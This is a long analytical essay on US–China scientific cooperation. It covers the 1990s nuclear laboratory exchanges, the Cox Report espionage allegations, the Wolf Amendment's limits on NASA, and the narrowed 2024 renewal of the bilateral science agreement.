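Seismologists estimate an explosion's yield with a formula such as *m* = *a* + *b* log *Y*, where *m* is the magnitude of the signal, *Y* is the yield in kilotons and *a* depends partly on the local rock. If *b* is 0.75, an error of 0.2 in *a* changes the estimated yield by a factor of nearly two. Better data on how signals travel through Chinese rock could reduce that error and allow outsiders to calculate the yields of past Chinese tests more accurately from their old recordings.

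The refusal lasted until late 1998, when the joint steering committee chose seismic monitoring of the test ban, with the same test institute, as one of the programme's next activities. China had conducted its last test in 1996 and signed the test ban that September. The institute had since taken charge of setting up China's monitoring equipment, which gave it a reason to want the expertise. The programme stopped before the work began, so it is unclear how much data the institute would have shared.

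Other Chinese limits were less dramatic. A senior manager told the Americans in May 1998 that the academy could study nuclear material management only to protect China's own stocks, while American laboratories worked on the problem worldwide. The civilian institute offered to install remote monitors on a small neutron generator to practise monitoring the production of bomb material. This would have let both sides test the method without giving foreigners access to a production reactor.

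### The refusal to share warhead locks

China had asked for American help with permissive action links, the coded locks for nuclear weapons, long before the laboratory programme existed. According to Hecker, Chinese specialists asked the former Los Alamos director Harold Agnew for this help when he toured their test site in 1982. Agnew took the request to Washington, where Energy Department officials refused, saying the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty did not allow it. Agnew thought the refusal was very short-sighted.

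The legal argument is open to doubt because the treaty forbids helping countries without nuclear weapons to obtain them, and it counts China among the five recognised nuclear powers. Officials had a better reason for caution if the Chinese wanted detailed designs, though Hecker does not say exactly what they asked for. The United States had already shared the general idea with the Soviet Union, a more dangerous rival at the time.

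Ding, who compares several decisions about sharing the locks, dates the American refusal to share them with China to the 1990s. Hecker describes no formal request in that decade, but the subject came up again indirectly. During his October 1994 visit, his hosts said they were particularly interested in working together on weapon safety and security. He recommended the subject to Curtis, but the interagency group left it off the list.

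The Americans had reason to think that China needed help. In their white paper, Hecker and his colleagues concluded that China relied more on careful handling than on safe warhead design to prevent accidents. A warhead is one-point safe if an accidental detonation of its explosive at a single point causes no significant nuclear explosion, and Chinese warheads did not appear to meet this standard. Hecker and his colleagues also thought that Russia might already have helped China with locks. If so, the American refusal had not kept the technology from China, and the United States had lost a chance to learn how Chinese weapons were protected.

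### Were the controls too tight?

Hecker had wanted the exchange to start with basic science, where he thought it was easiest to build trust, and then move on to sensitive subjects such as warhead safety. The government instead started with the subjects that served its policy most directly. The table compares the four areas he recommended after his October 1994 visit with what the interagency group allowed.

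| Hecker's proposal | What the group allowed |
|---|---|
| Scientific research | Only atmospheric science related to nonproliferation |
| Converting defence work to civilian uses, especially sustainable development | Not on the list; by 1998 the two sides were discussing nuclear waste and cleaner coal |
| Nonproliferation, especially the control of nuclear material | Approved, along with test ban monitoring and later export control |
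| Nuclear weapon safety | Not on the list |

In his 2026 account, Hecker calls the bureaucracy "stifling" and blames the narrow scope for the loss of close ties with Chinese weapons scientists. The Energy Department also brought in other American laboratories with expertise in nuclear material, and China brought in civilian institutes, which shifted attention further from the weapons designers. The main project covered a field that employed few of the academy's staff, which supports Hecker's complaint. The academy's former director, Hu Side, told him in 2004 that only about 100 of its 20,000 employees worked on protecting nuclear material and related subjects.

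There was a serious case for control, though. China had more to learn than Russia did, because it had conducted only 45 or 46 nuclear tests, compared with 715 by the Soviet Union and 1,054 by the United States. American and Russian weapons scientists therefore met more nearly as equals. Most of Washington also worried about Chinese espionage and about China's links to the nuclear and missile programmes of Pakistan and North Korea, since anything China learned might spread to them.

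Some of the scientific topics also carried risks. The academy's list of possible subjects included shock waves, computational physics and laser fusion. Weapons designers need to know how materials behave under extreme pressure and how to simulate an explosion on a computer. Laboratory managers told GAO that most laser fusion research was unclassified and published worldwide, but the Energy Department treated the subject as sensitive because of its connection with weapons testing.

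China was also still developing new warheads. It conducted a nuclear test on 7 October 1994, the week Hecker visited the academy, though he did not know about it at the time. Hecker, citing a recent history of the Chinese programme, writes that the test demonstrated principles for a more advanced generation of warheads. A reviewer who knew of such tests would have had good reason to hesitate over a joint project on shock waves.

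Hecker argues that China was more interested in how American laboratories worked than in particular secrets. This is partly his answer to accusations of theft, but it also supports the case for control. He says that scientists trained in the West later taught the academy to check its computer codes against experiments and to run those experiments with more discipline. This tacit knowledge strengthened the weapons programme. Long collaborations in basic science might have passed on more of it, even if nobody revealed a secret.

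American restrictions could not isolate the academy. In May 1993 a team from a Russian weapons laboratory went to Mianyang to calibrate pressure sensors used in experiments relevant to nuclear weapons. Hecker found evidence of extensive cooperation between Russian and Chinese weapons institutes from then on, but little sign of the work on security and safeguards that the Americans wanted. By refusing to discuss the science, the United States may have given up access and influence without denying China much knowledge.

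Hecker argues convincingly that the narrow scope weakened the laboratories' contacts with Chinese weapons designers. It is less clear whether a broader programme would have been worth the risk. Di Capua says that the approved exchanges never came close to information that could benefit China's weapons. His claim is plausible given the topics, though he worked on the programme himself. Even if he is right, exchanges on shock waves or warhead safety might not have been as safe.

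The government could have chosen a middle course. Einhorn's letter allowed new subjects case by case, and the academy's list included some that were much less sensitive than shock waves, such as environmental strategy and the use of neutron beams in biology. Approving one or two of these early would have kept more scientists in contact while officials watched how the exchange developed. Hecker and his colleagues hoped to win a wider scope by first showing results in the permitted areas. They had some results by 1998, but the programme collapsed early the next year, after a congressional committee accused China of stealing nuclear secrets.

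## The Cox Report and the failed attempts to resume the laboratory programme

The committee whose report ended the laboratory programme began by investigating satellites. In April 1998 the *New York Times* reported that the Justice Department was examining whether Loral and Hughes had illegally helped China improve its rockets. It also reported that Loral's chairman was the largest individual donor to the Democratic Party in the 1996 election cycle. Loral denied seeking political favours. In June the House of Representatives set up a select committee of five Republicans and four Democrats under Christopher Cox, a Republican from California.

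The committee began examining nuclear weapons secrets only after 15 October, when Donald Rumsfeld, a former defense secretary who had led a study of missile threats, pointed to a problem in that area. According to the Congressional Research Service, the committee heard testimony on the subject on only two days, from the Energy Department, the CIA and the FBI. It unanimously approved a classified report on 30 December and published a declassified version on 25 May 1999.

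John Spratt, one of the Democrats, said that day that there had been "too little time to conduct an independent investigation" of nuclear espionage. The committee had relied on a few witnesses without checking their testimony with experts at the weapons laboratories. According to the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky, who wrote the nuclear weapons chapter of the Stanford assessment by Johnston and colleagues, Democrats supported the report anyway because their leaders had decided to keep the issue out of the coming election campaigns. If he is right, the unanimous vote is weak evidence that the members agreed on the findings.

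### What the committee said about the exchanges

The committee wrote that senior managers of China's nuclear weapons academy had visited American weapons laboratories at least twice in the mid-to-late 1990s "to acquire information and collect intelligence". It acknowledged that discussions were supposed to cover only arms control and nuclear accounting, but said visits and conferences let Chinese scientists meet Americans "outside of official meetings", which made it easier to target people who knew about weapons. It accused the Chinese scientists of misleading the United States about their aims and technical progress, and complained that the American government had never made a definitive assessment of the risks and benefits of such contacts.

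In the passage reproduced in Di Capua's chapter of the Stanford assessment, the committee alleged that China used the visits to gather intelligence and find targets, but it did not name any secret that had passed through the programme. Di Capua, who had worked on the programme at Livermore, read the passage more broadly, as a claim that the exchanges had been a "pipeline" for secrets.

Readers could easily miss the difference, because the passage appeared in a chapter on the theft of warhead designs. In a note under a similar heading, the committee cited a newspaper report about a US–China meeting on high-energy physics. Panofsky, who attended, says the meeting dealt with Chinese funding for basic research and had nothing to do with warheads.

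### Did China obtain warhead secrets?

The main evidence reached the CIA in 1995, when a "walk-in" (someone who volunteers information to an intelligence service) handed over a secret Chinese document. It contained design information on the W88, a compact American warhead carried by submarine-launched Trident II missiles, and technical information on five other warheads. According to the committee, Chinese intelligence had directed the walk-in. Why China would reveal its own espionage remains unclear. China may have wanted to make its arsenal look more formidable, or to set off a disruptive spy hunt in the United States.

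The committee concluded that China had stolen classified information on seven warheads, including every type then deployed on American ballistic missiles. It also said the theft had given China design information "on a par with our own".

In April 1999 the American intelligence agencies finished a more cautious assessment of the damage. An independent panel under David Jeremiah, a retired admiral, reviewed it and agreed with its main findings. According to the Congressional Research Service's summary, the agencies concluded that China had obtained classified information by espionage and that this had "probably accelerated" its development of future weapons. The information included at least basic designs for several re-entry vehicles, the shells that protect warheads as they fall back through the atmosphere. But the agencies did not know whether China had any blueprints. They thought China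 had more likely used the information to guide its own designs than to copy American ones, and they saw no resulting change in its deployed weapons.

Spratt's account of the intelligence helps explain the gap between these conclusions. He said China had obtained design information on two warheads, the W88 and the W70. The W70 had a neutron bomb version, which kills mainly by radiation. For four other warheads, China had obtained classified facts such as the ratio of weight to explosive yield, but no designs. An engineer can learn from such a ratio what is achievable, but not how to achieve it, so a count of seven warheads makes the loss sound more uniform than it probably was.

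Panofsky was more sceptical than the Jeremiah panel. He argued that readers of the declassified report could not judge how far the stolen information went beyond what was already public, or what Chinese designers had worked out for themselves. Even if China had the W88 design, he saw little military danger. China had only about twenty missiles that could reach the United States, and smaller warheads would mainly help it make such missiles mobile and therefore harder to destroy.

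The dispute is over how much the loss mattered. Panofsky accepted that the document, if it was genuine and contained real secrets, showed that China had gained access to classified information. Nicholas Rostow, the committee's former deputy staff director, replied that its important findings rested almost entirely on classified evidence. That is a partial answer to Panofsky, who was criticising the public version, but a much weaker one to the Jeremiah panel, which reviewed the intelligence agencies' own assessment and still did not publicly endorse the committee's broader claims.

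China therefore very probably obtained some American warhead secrets, though the public evidence does not show how many it obtained or how much they helped. Hecker, a severe critic of the committee, also accepts the panel's view that China used stolen information to inform its own designs.

### Were the exchanges the source?

The dates all but rule out the laboratory programme as the source of the W88 information. The table lists the suspected losses alongside the contacts taking place at the time.

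| Period | Suspected loss of warhead information | US–China laboratory contacts |
|---|---|---|
| Late 1970s to early 1980s | Neutron bomb design | First scientific delegations and individual visits |
| 1984–1988 | W88 design and limited data on four other warheads | Visits between weapons scientists; Chinese researchers working in basic physics at Los Alamos |
| 1995 | Possible further neutron bomb data | Steering groups begin to meet |
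| 1996–1998 | No specific case made public | Workshops and joint projects |

The document that the walk-in delivered reportedly dated from 1988, six years before the State Department authorised the programme. Only the suspected loss of 1995 overlaps with the programme. American intelligence learned in early 1996 that China had sought more neutron bomb data in 1995. Spratt said the evidence that China had obtained any was "limited". The government reportedly had no evidence that a weapons laboratory was involved.

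The looser contacts of the 1980s are harder to rule out as a source of China's progress. The intelligence agencies listed contact with American and other foreign scientists among the possible sources, along with espionage, conferences, publications, leaks to the press, declassified documents and China's own research. They said they could not determine how much each had contributed.

At least one American did reveal secrets in person during those years. Peter Lee, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos, admitted in 1997 that on a trip to China in January 1985 he had told nuclear scientists about classified work on using lasers to simulate thermonuclear explosions. He also admitted failing to disclose that he had lectured in China in May 1997 about satellite radar for tracking submarines. By then he worked for the aerospace company TRW, and his lectures were not part of the laboratory programme.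 The judge sentenced him to a year in a halfway house. Prosecutors did not charge him with espionage, partly because the Energy Department had declassified the laser information in 1993.

Investigators eventually looked beyond the weapons designers. By November 1999 the FBI had reportedly traced errors in the Chinese document to one of the organisations that assembled the finished weapon, possibly Sandia, its operator Lockheed Martin, or the Navy. The following year the inquiry shifted towards the Pentagon and its contractors. The W88 design had circulated widely among the people who built and deployed the weapon, so a spy could have obtained it without access to a laboratory exchange.

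### Did review fail?

The committee declared that security at the weapons laboratories did "not meet even minimal standards". Panofsky objected that the committee never defined those standards, and pointed to the guards, clearance checks and automated gates already in place. But he conceded that there had been security lapses and that counterintelligence seemed inadequate.

A separate panel for President Clinton, led by the former senator Warren Rudman, largely agreed with the committee on this point. It blamed "organizational disarray, managerial neglect, and a culture of arrogance" at the Energy Department and its laboratories. It also found that Chinese intelligence services were good at getting information from unprepared staff by asking seemingly innocent questions. It still recommended that visits by foreign scientists continue.

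Poor general security at the laboratories does not prove that the programme's own controls failed. Di Capua lists the approvals, escorts and briefings that accompanied each activity, and points out that the committee did not discuss them. This is a serious omission, although he says more about how the controls were supposed to work than about how often they did. Congressional auditors found that two of the three laboratories had checked the backgrounds of hardly any Chinese visitors, which is a reason for caution.

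No secret is publicly known to have leaked through a programme meeting. The controls may have worked, or the topics may have been so harmless that the controls hardly mattered. A leak may also have gone unnoticed.

The Jeremiah panel recommended a separate assessment of formal and informal contacts with Chinese and Russian laboratories, and noted the contacts' potential value for nuclear safety and nonproliferation. The Cox committee wanted much the same study, but the panel was more open to the possibility that the contacts were worthwhile. The panel's public findings do not include a verdict on the programme's controls.

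### The conversation in the hotel room

The committee's best argument was about contact outside official meetings, which no list of permitted topics can control. An incident in June 1988 shows the risk. Wen Ho Lee, a physicist at Los Alamos, was visiting a Chinese weapons institute with his laboratory's approval. By his own account, two weapons scientists came to his hotel room and asked about detonation points in a nuclear warhead. He replied that he didn't know and was not interested in discussing it. One of the two scientists was Hu Side, who became head of the Chinese academy in 1994 and Hecker's main contact there.

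Lee left the conversation out of his trip report because he feared getting into trouble, and did not tell officials about it until December 1998. The laboratories later interviewed travellers on their return, but such interviews depend on scientists admitting to awkward encounters. Scientists are more likely to do so if reporting promptly does not put their careers at risk.

The programme required Americans to travel in groups and bring their own interpreters, which would have made such an approach harder but not impossible. The remaining risk is a good reason to keep people with the most sensitive knowledge out of an exchange, even if its topics are harmless. It is a weaker reason to end the exchange, since the same scientists can meet at international conferences, where their governments have less control. Panofsky adds that much classified information is in people's heads, so barriers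 can reduce opportunities to pass it on but cannot stop someone who is determined to do so.

### The Wen Ho Lee case and the end of the programme

China began to withdraw in February 1999, after the committee's conclusions started to become public. The institute that had run China's nuclear tests told the Americans that joint work on monitoring the test ban would have to wait for a better time. The China Institute of Atomic Energy, which had hosted the successful demonstration the previous summer, postponed a visit by Energy Department officials. Sha Zukang, the foreign ministry's head of arms control, cancelled China's participation in a meeting at Sandia because a Chinese official's presence at a weapons laboratory would inflame passions further.

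On 6 March the *New York Times* reported that China had stolen nuclear secrets from Los Alamos. Two days later the laboratory dismissed Lee, a US citizen born in Taiwan, whom the FBI had been investigating over the W88. The FBI's own field office had questioned in January whether he was the right suspect. In December prosecutors charged him with 59 counts of mishandling nuclear weapons information, but not with espionage. He had copied files used to simulate nuclear explosions to an unclassified system and to tapes, which he said were backups. The files were not formally classified at the time, though they required protection.

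Lee spent nine months in jail without bail, much of it in solitary confinement. On 13 September 2000 he pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling national defense information, and the judge released him with an apology. The *Times* later acknowledged that its coverage had fallen short of its standards.

Hecker thinks the charge Lee pleaded guilty to understates "egregious security violations" over many years. He has a personal interest in the matter. The Energy Department announced in August 1999 that it would discipline three employees over the affair, and press reports named Hecker, who directed Los Alamos until 1997, as one of them.

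Lee's offence involved computer files he had access to as an employee and had nothing to do with the laboratory programme, but the accusations against Los Alamos made any contact with Chinese weapons scientists hard to defend. In June 1999 the House voted 266 to 159 against a two-year ban on visits to the national laboratories by people from sensitive countries. But a law passed in October suspended such visits until the FBI, the CIA and the Energy Department's counterintelligence chief had certified the security measures. The energy secretary could make exceptions, and in December he said he would start making them.

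The programme ended over losses that mostly predated it, and no one showed that its controls had failed. Its organisers had foreseen that even an imagined mishap could destroy it, but their controls were designed to prevent new leaks and offered no defence against an accusation about an old one. An independent study of what each side had learned, finished before the scandal, might have helped, because officials could have cited it instead of relying on assurances from the people who ran the exchange.

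### The letter that Washington would not write

By late 2003 relations between the two governments had improved, and Linton Brooks, who headed the agency in charge of the American weapons laboratories, wrote to propose resuming cooperation. In January 2004 Hu Side told Hecker in Beijing that he supported the idea. But General Qian Shaojun, who oversaw Chinese nuclear weapons research, wanted a new letter from a senior Energy Department official stating that the past cooperation had been "legal and mutually beneficial".

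Brooks tried several times in 2005 and 2006 to get a suitable letter approved. He told Hecker that other officials in the Bush administration would accept the word "legal" but not "beneficial", because the Cox Report had convinced them that the United States could not have gained anything. Cox was by then chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission and still well regarded among Republicans. Brooks finally said that the Chinese would have to get over it and focus on the future.

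The wording mattered to Qian because the report had also hurt the Chinese scientists. Hu explained that the Chinese public had known little about the country's nuclear programme until the media spread the accusation that its success depended on stolen designs. Many people believed the accusation, including relatives and friends of the programme's pioneers. The Chinese government tried to restore the scientists' reputations by awarding them medals at a well-publicised ceremony. An American statement that both sides had benefited would have contradicted the idea that the Chinese had only taken.

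Hecker heard this from Hu and other Chinese scientists, and the story suits his own view of the report. Still, it explains why China held out for a sentence that would have had almost no technical consequences for the United States. The difficulty for American officials was political, because they would have had to contradict a report that all the committee's members had approved.

The programme faced other obstacles besides the letter. Hu said the academy wanted to work on fundamental science, since few of its employees dealt with the security of nuclear material. But the academy's main task was to maintain China's warheads without test explosions. In 1996 Congress had barred the Energy Department from funding cooperation with China on nuclear weapons technology, including warhead safety. Two years later it permanently banned joint work on maintaining warheads without tests. Basic physics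 might have been legal, but officials would have had to decide where it became weapons research.

Los Alamos tried to address such concerns in August 2004 with a plan that listed the benefits, risks and safeguards for each proposed subject, from nuclear smuggling to superconducting materials. Hu agreed that government officials should have a larger role, and Chinese participants were later told not to use the term "lab-to-lab". Barack Obama supported resuming the exchanges when he ran for president in 2008, but his administration did not write the letter either.

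### Work with civilian institutes

Cooperation continued where China did not require the letter. In May 2005 Los Alamos led a workshop at the China Institute of Atomic Energy on combining alarms, barriers and nuclear accounting in one system. Brooks attended the opening with the chairman of China's atomic energy authority. The subject and location were close to those of the 1998 demonstration, but this time the weapons academy took little part.

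The two countries also worked together to keep radioactive material away from terrorists before the 2008 Beijing Olympics. Hospitals and factories use strong radiation sources that could contaminate a crowded area if someone dispersed them with ordinary explosives. American laboratories and Chinese agencies removed thousands of sources from 13 sites and improved physical protection at 11 facilities on eight sites near the Olympic venues. Those facilities held material with a total radioactivity of 7 million curies. A curie is roughly the radioactivity of one gram of radium.

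A larger project followed under Obama, when the governments agreed in 2011 to set up a nuclear security training centre in Beijing. It opened in March 2016. Hecker, who had moved to Stanford University, meanwhile held workshops on nuclear terrorism, tracing nuclear material and North Korea's weapons, attended by scientists from the academy's theoretical institute. As an academic, he could discuss many of the subjects the laboratories had hoped to pursue. After 2013, however, China severely restricted its participants' foreign travel, and most meetings took place in China.

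It is uncertain how much this work improved security at China's weapons sites, which had been Hecker's original concern. He writes in one place that the Americans cannot be sure how much the military side adopted, because they had lost direct contact, and in another that cooperation greatly improved security at all Chinese nuclear sites. The first statement is easier to support, because the academy could learn from China's civilian institutes but no American could observe the result.

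The academy meanwhile kept working with Russian weapons institutes. In June 2020 its president sent them medical supplies and a letter that referred to their long and continuing cooperation.

The remaining American contacts shrank after 2018. The Covid pandemic interrupted the Stanford workshops, and by 2026 Hecker described technical cooperation with China on nuclear matters as "essentially nonexistent", with only limited unofficial dialogue. He sees little American political support for reviving cooperation. A recent congressional report, *Containment Breach*, accuses the Energy Department of letting China exploit its research, and Hecker finds it "alarmingly like the Cox Report".

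## US limits on space and science cooperation with China since 2011

Congress itself set the limits on space cooperation with China, whereas in the nuclear laboratory programme officials chose the permitted subjects and could add to them without asking Congress. Since 2011, a spending provision known as the Wolf Amendment has barred NASA from working one-to-one with China. It is named after Frank Wolf, the Virginia Republican who chaired the House subcommittee responsible for NASA's budget. Other government science stayed under a 1979 agreement that encouraged cooperation in almost any field until the two countries narrowed it in December 2024.

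### What the Wolf Amendment forbids

The provision is a condition on NASA's funding, so Congress has to renew it in each year's spending law. It is section 526 of the fiscal year 2026 bill, printed in the Congressional Record (2026). The House passed that bill by 397 votes to 28 and the Senate by 82 to 15, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*. The bill also covered the budgets of several departments, so those votes are weak evidence of how many members support this clause.

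Section 526 bars NASA and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) from spending money to "coordinate bilaterally in any way with China" or with a Chinese-owned company, unless a new law specifically authorises the activity. It also bars them from using the money to host official Chinese visitors at NASA facilities. A separate section requires NASA, the Commerce Department and the National Science Foundation to report quarterly to Congress on their employees' official travel to China.

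NASA or OSTP can exempt an activity from the ban without a new law if, after consulting the FBI, it certifies that the activity poses "no risk" of giving China technology, data or other information that matters for national or economic security. It must also certify that the activity will involve no knowing contact with officials whom the United States has found to be directly involved in human rights violations. NASA or OSTP must submit the certification to the FBI and the appropriations committees of both houses at least 30 days before the activity, and include the activity's purpose, agenda, main participants, place and time.

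The text requires NASA only to notify the committees, although news reports often say it needs the approval of Congress. NASA must also consult the FBI, but the text gives the FBI no explicit veto. NASA still has good reason to listen to a committee's objections, since the same committee writes its budget.

The "no risk" standard is hard to meet because almost any conversation between engineers carries some risk, and NASA may not weigh a small risk against a large benefit. The standard is easiest to meet when the two sides exchange a fixed piece of data. An open-ended project would be very hard to certify because nobody can write its agenda a month ahead.

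### A conference and three exchanges

The ban covers only bilateral work, but in 2013 NASA staff misapplied it to an international conference. The meeting, planned for that November at NASA's Ames Research Center in California, was about results from Kepler, a telescope that searched for planets around other stars. The organisers turned away Chinese applicants, including some who worked at American universities, and several American astronomers announced a boycott. In October Wolf wrote to NASA's administrator, Charles Bolden, that the law restricted dealings with the Chinese government and Chinese companies and did not apply to individual scientists at a multinational meeting.

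NASA headquarters reversed the decision. No certification was necessary, and the only information involved was what astronomers planned to present at an open conference. Wolf was partly responsible, because earlier that year he had pressed NASA over Chinese researchers at its centres, and the agency had responded by freezing new access for Chinese nationals. After that, managers were likely to read the law as broadly as they could.

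NASA and China made their first known exchange under the ban when China landed its Chang'e-4 probe on the far side of the Moon on 3 January 2019 (Fortune, 2019). NASA hoped to use a spacecraft in lunar orbit to observe the plume raised by the lander's engine, which would help scientists predict how later landings disturb the surface. China supplied the time and coordinates of the landing, and NASA supplied information about its orbiter. Fortune noted that, with the US government partly shut down, it was unclear whether Congress had agreed to the exchange.

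NASA later told *Scientific American* that it had "made the appropriate certification to Congress", so the approval was NASA's own. The scientific return was small, according to the magazine's article *Farside Politics*. The orbiter was badly placed during the landing, and when it passed nearby about 40 minutes later, its ultraviolet instrument detected no exhaust gas. The orbiter photographed the lander on 30 January. The two agencies agreed to present any significant findings to a United Nations committee, and NASA made its data public. John Logsdon, a space policy specialist at George Washington University, called the episode "a one-time, ad hoc thing".

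A second exchange followed in 2021, after China's Tianwen-1 probe entered orbit around Mars on 10 February. SpaceNews reported that Steve Jurczyk, NASA's acting administrator, told an advisory committee on commercial spaceflight that China had given NASA the probe's ephemeris, a table of its predicted positions, so that NASA could check for possible collisions with other orbiters. Caixin Global (2021) reported that Wu Weiren, the chief designer of China's lunar programme, described the exchange as mutual, with each side providing orbit data for its own probes.

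Each side needs the other's orbital data because a small timing error produces a large position error. A spacecraft in low Mars orbit travels more than three kilometres a second, so a forecast that is ten seconds out will misplace it by more than 30 kilometres. But an ephemeris, which lists a spacecraft's predicted positions, reveals almost nothing about how the craft works. Congress had passed no law authorising this exchange, so NASA presumably certified it, as it had the 2019 exchange. Click2Houston (2021) quoted Jurczyk describing such contacts as "targeted engagement".

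The third case involved Chinese samples, about 1.7 kilograms of lunar rock and soil that the Chang'e-5 mission brought back in December 2020. They were the first new lunar samples since a Soviet mission in 1976. In 2023 China invited foreign scientists to apply to borrow them. The ban also covers researchers who use NASA grants, so NASA certified to Congress late that year that they could apply for these particular samples. China's space agency chose the borrowers and in April 2025 named seven institutions in six countries, including Brown University and Stony Brook University in the United States.

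These exchanges were safe partly because they were limited and did not require American engineers to explain designs to Chinese engineers. Two involved little more than positions and times, and the third sent rock from China to American laboratories.

### Whether the ban protects American technology

Supporters of the ban can point to the 1990s, when American engineers investigating failed Chinese launches probably helped China make its rockets more reliable. A joint crewed mission would give engineers many more chances to pass on expertise, because they would spend years working out how two spacecraft dock or how one crew could use the other's life support. Much of what they learned from each other would be tacit knowledge.

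The ban has very probably prevented some transfers of this kind, because there have been no joint projects. How much that is worth is harder to say. *Stop letting China exploit NASA research* (2026), a June editorial in the Washington Examiner, complained that this exploitation had gone on for far too long and called for strict enforcement. If the complaint is correct, it supports the case for protection, but it also means that the ban has not provided that protection in fifteen years. NASA publishes much of its science, and a rule about bilateral contacts cannot stop anyone from reading it.

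The ban also limits what the United States learns about China's space programme. SpaceNews reported that NASA's knowledge of the programme comes largely from public sources because the law restricts the agency's contacts. CNN's *This year could mark a space-race tipping point* (2026) notes that Chinese secrecy makes it hard to be certain which country is ahead. NASA engineers have had no opportunity comparable to American nuclear scientists' visits to China's weapons laboratories in the 1990s.

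### Whether it pushed China to build its own programme

Critics often say the ban backfired. The headline of Space Daily's *China was effectively shut out of the International Space Station* (2026) says that China was excluded after the law passed in 2011, "so it built its own". China has done well without NASA. CNN notes that it has put a modern station, Tiangong, into orbit, is the only country to have brought back soil from the far side of the Moon, and plans a permanent settlement on the Moon by 2040.

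China's space station and lunar programmes began before the 2011 ban, so the dates don't support the claim that the ban caused them. China's leaders approved a crewed programme in 1992, with a space station as its final stage, and the first Chinese astronaut flew in 2003. The lunar orbiters Chang'e-1 and Chang'e-2 flew in 2007 and 2010. China launched its first small orbital laboratory in September 2011, five months after the ban became law, so its engineers must have done most of the work before then.

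The ban may still have strengthened a decision China had already made, much as American launch conditions strengthened Europe's decision to build the Ariane rocket. It removed any chance that China would come to depend on a shared station, and it gave supporters of an independent programme a good argument. It did not isolate China. The European Space Agency had agreed in 2005 to provide ground stations for the Chang'e missions, and by 2019 it was discussing astronaut training with Chinese officials.

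According to Wu, American scientists at an international conference asked China to keep its relay satellite, Queqiao, operating for longer so that they could plan their own mission to the far side of the Moon. Wu told this story on Chinese state television, and it flattered China, but the request would have made technical sense. A spacecraft on the far side cannot send radio signals directly to Earth, and Queqiao can relay them.

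### The science agreement of 1979

Jimmy Carter and Deng Xiaoping signed the US–China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement on 31 January 1979, weeks after their countries established diplomatic relations. Washington wanted closer ties with China partly as a counterweight to the Soviet Union, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement* (2024). The agreement sets common terms under which agencies make their own arrangements, without committing either side to any particular project. Agencies have added about 30 protocols and 40 sub-agreements, on subjects from agriculture to nuclear fusion.

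A joint commission is supposed to meet every year to plan the work. China's science ministry leads its side and OSTP leads the American one, although the Wolf Amendment restricts OSTP as well as NASA. In May 2011, soon after the restriction took effect, OSTP spent about $3,500 on meetings with Chinese officials. Justice Department lawyers argued that Congress could not limit the president's diplomacy in this way, but congressional auditors concluded that OSTP had broken the law.

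In *The U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement Is Not Yet Obsolete*, the Washington think tank CSIS credits one long-running US-China study with helping to prevent millions of birth defects and says joint influenza monitoring has been critical to improving the seasonal vaccine.

Critics of the agreement object mainly to commercial losses and uneven access. In 2017 American patent officials identified more than 400 Chinese patents that came from joint projects and that China had commercialised without commercial benefit to the United States. The number doesn't show what the patents were worth, or that anyone broke the rules. China also reportedly withheld influenza strains that American vaccine makers needed, and in 2019 it cut off access to American-funded coronavirus research in Wuhan.

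Congress had once required an assessment broad enough to cover such losses. A defence law for 2003 directed the president to set up an interagency process for science agreements with China, and three departments and the CIA to report every two years on how the agreement helped China's economy, military and industry. Congress repealed the reporting requirement in 2016, seven years before the argument over renewal began.

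### The renewal of December 2024

The agreement was due to expire in August 2023. The two governments extended it twice, by six months each time, while they negotiated. They let it lapse on 27 August 2024 and signed a five-year renewal on 13 December.

The new version of the US-China science and technology agreement covers only basic research, which aims to understand nature rather than develop a particular product. It excludes work on developing critical and emerging technologies (McKenzie 2024, *US and China Narrow Scope of S&T Cooperation Agreement*). The ABC News report *US updates a science and technology pact with China* lists AI and quantum computing among the excluded fields. Basic research and excluded technology can overlap. For example, research on how quantum states decay is basic science, but it can also be useful for building quantum computers.

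The renewal also covers only cooperation between governments. The old text had encouraged links between universities too, and China had always read it as supporting scientific contact in general. The change does not forbid joint research by universities, which do most of it. But a professor who has to defend a project with a Chinese colleague can no longer cite the agreement as a sign that both governments approve.

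A State Department official quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) gave data from earthquake sensors as an example of permitted work. Even that subject can be sensitive, since China's nuclear test institute turned down a joint seismic study in 1996.

Several of the new safeguards concern the treatment of people and data:

- Each government is to use its "best efforts" to let researchers and equipment in and out promptly, and to give access to relevant places, institutions and data.
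- Neither "should" arbitrarily detain, harass or threaten participants, or prevent them from leaving the country.
- An annex sets out how the governments can exchange data on equal terms, which had become harder after China passed a data security law in 2021.
- There are stronger provisions on settling disputes and, according to Energy Daily, an exit clause in case one side does not comply.

The words "best efforts" and "should" give each government considerable discretion. The US review process is probably the more effective control. The South China Morning Post reported that several US agencies now review both current and proposed projects. China IPR (2025), a blog on Chinese intellectual property law, describes this as clearing technological work in advance within the US government.

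The same blog found that the English text makes joint activities subject to each country's "laws and regulations", while the Chinese text translates "regulations" with a word for a lower grade of rule. An earlier Chinese regulation conflicted with the agreement over who owned jointly developed technology until China changed it in 2019, after the United States brought a trade case. The blog's concern is that a minor Chinese agency could now bring the conflict back with a low-level rule. The discrepancy matters even if no agency issues such a rule, because a careful reading of the translation before signing would have removed the doubt.

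### A framework with little in it

The governments did not publish the new text until April 2025, four months after signing it, according to the National Committee on US–China Relations (NCUSCR, 2025). By the end of that month, press reports suggested that the State Department would close the office that handled its science agreements, according to China IPR.

CSIS found cooperation between the two governments still "highly constrained" after the text of the agreement appeared, and listed other obstacles. Export controls had spread to so many fields that little research was clearly free of them. The US government had sharply cut science funding, and the National Institutes of Health had told researchers not to share their grants with foreign partners. These obstacles had little to do with the agreement's wording, and a wider scope would not have removed them.

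Cooperation showed little sign of recovery in 2026. In May the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) described it as "more selective and layered", but its examples were the renewal of the science agreement, education initiatives and a youth dialogue on AI. When the two presidents met in Washington in September, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) listed the loan of two giant pandas and a new government dialogue on AI, a field that the science agreement excludes. The list did not include the agreement, but this is weak evidence because leaders usually announce new things and the agreement was already in force.

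### Two ways of writing a limit into law

The Wolf Amendment forbids cooperation by default but allows exceptions, while the science agreement allows cooperation except in certain fields. For example, American scientists might want to compare their data on a solar storm with measurements made by Chinese scientists.

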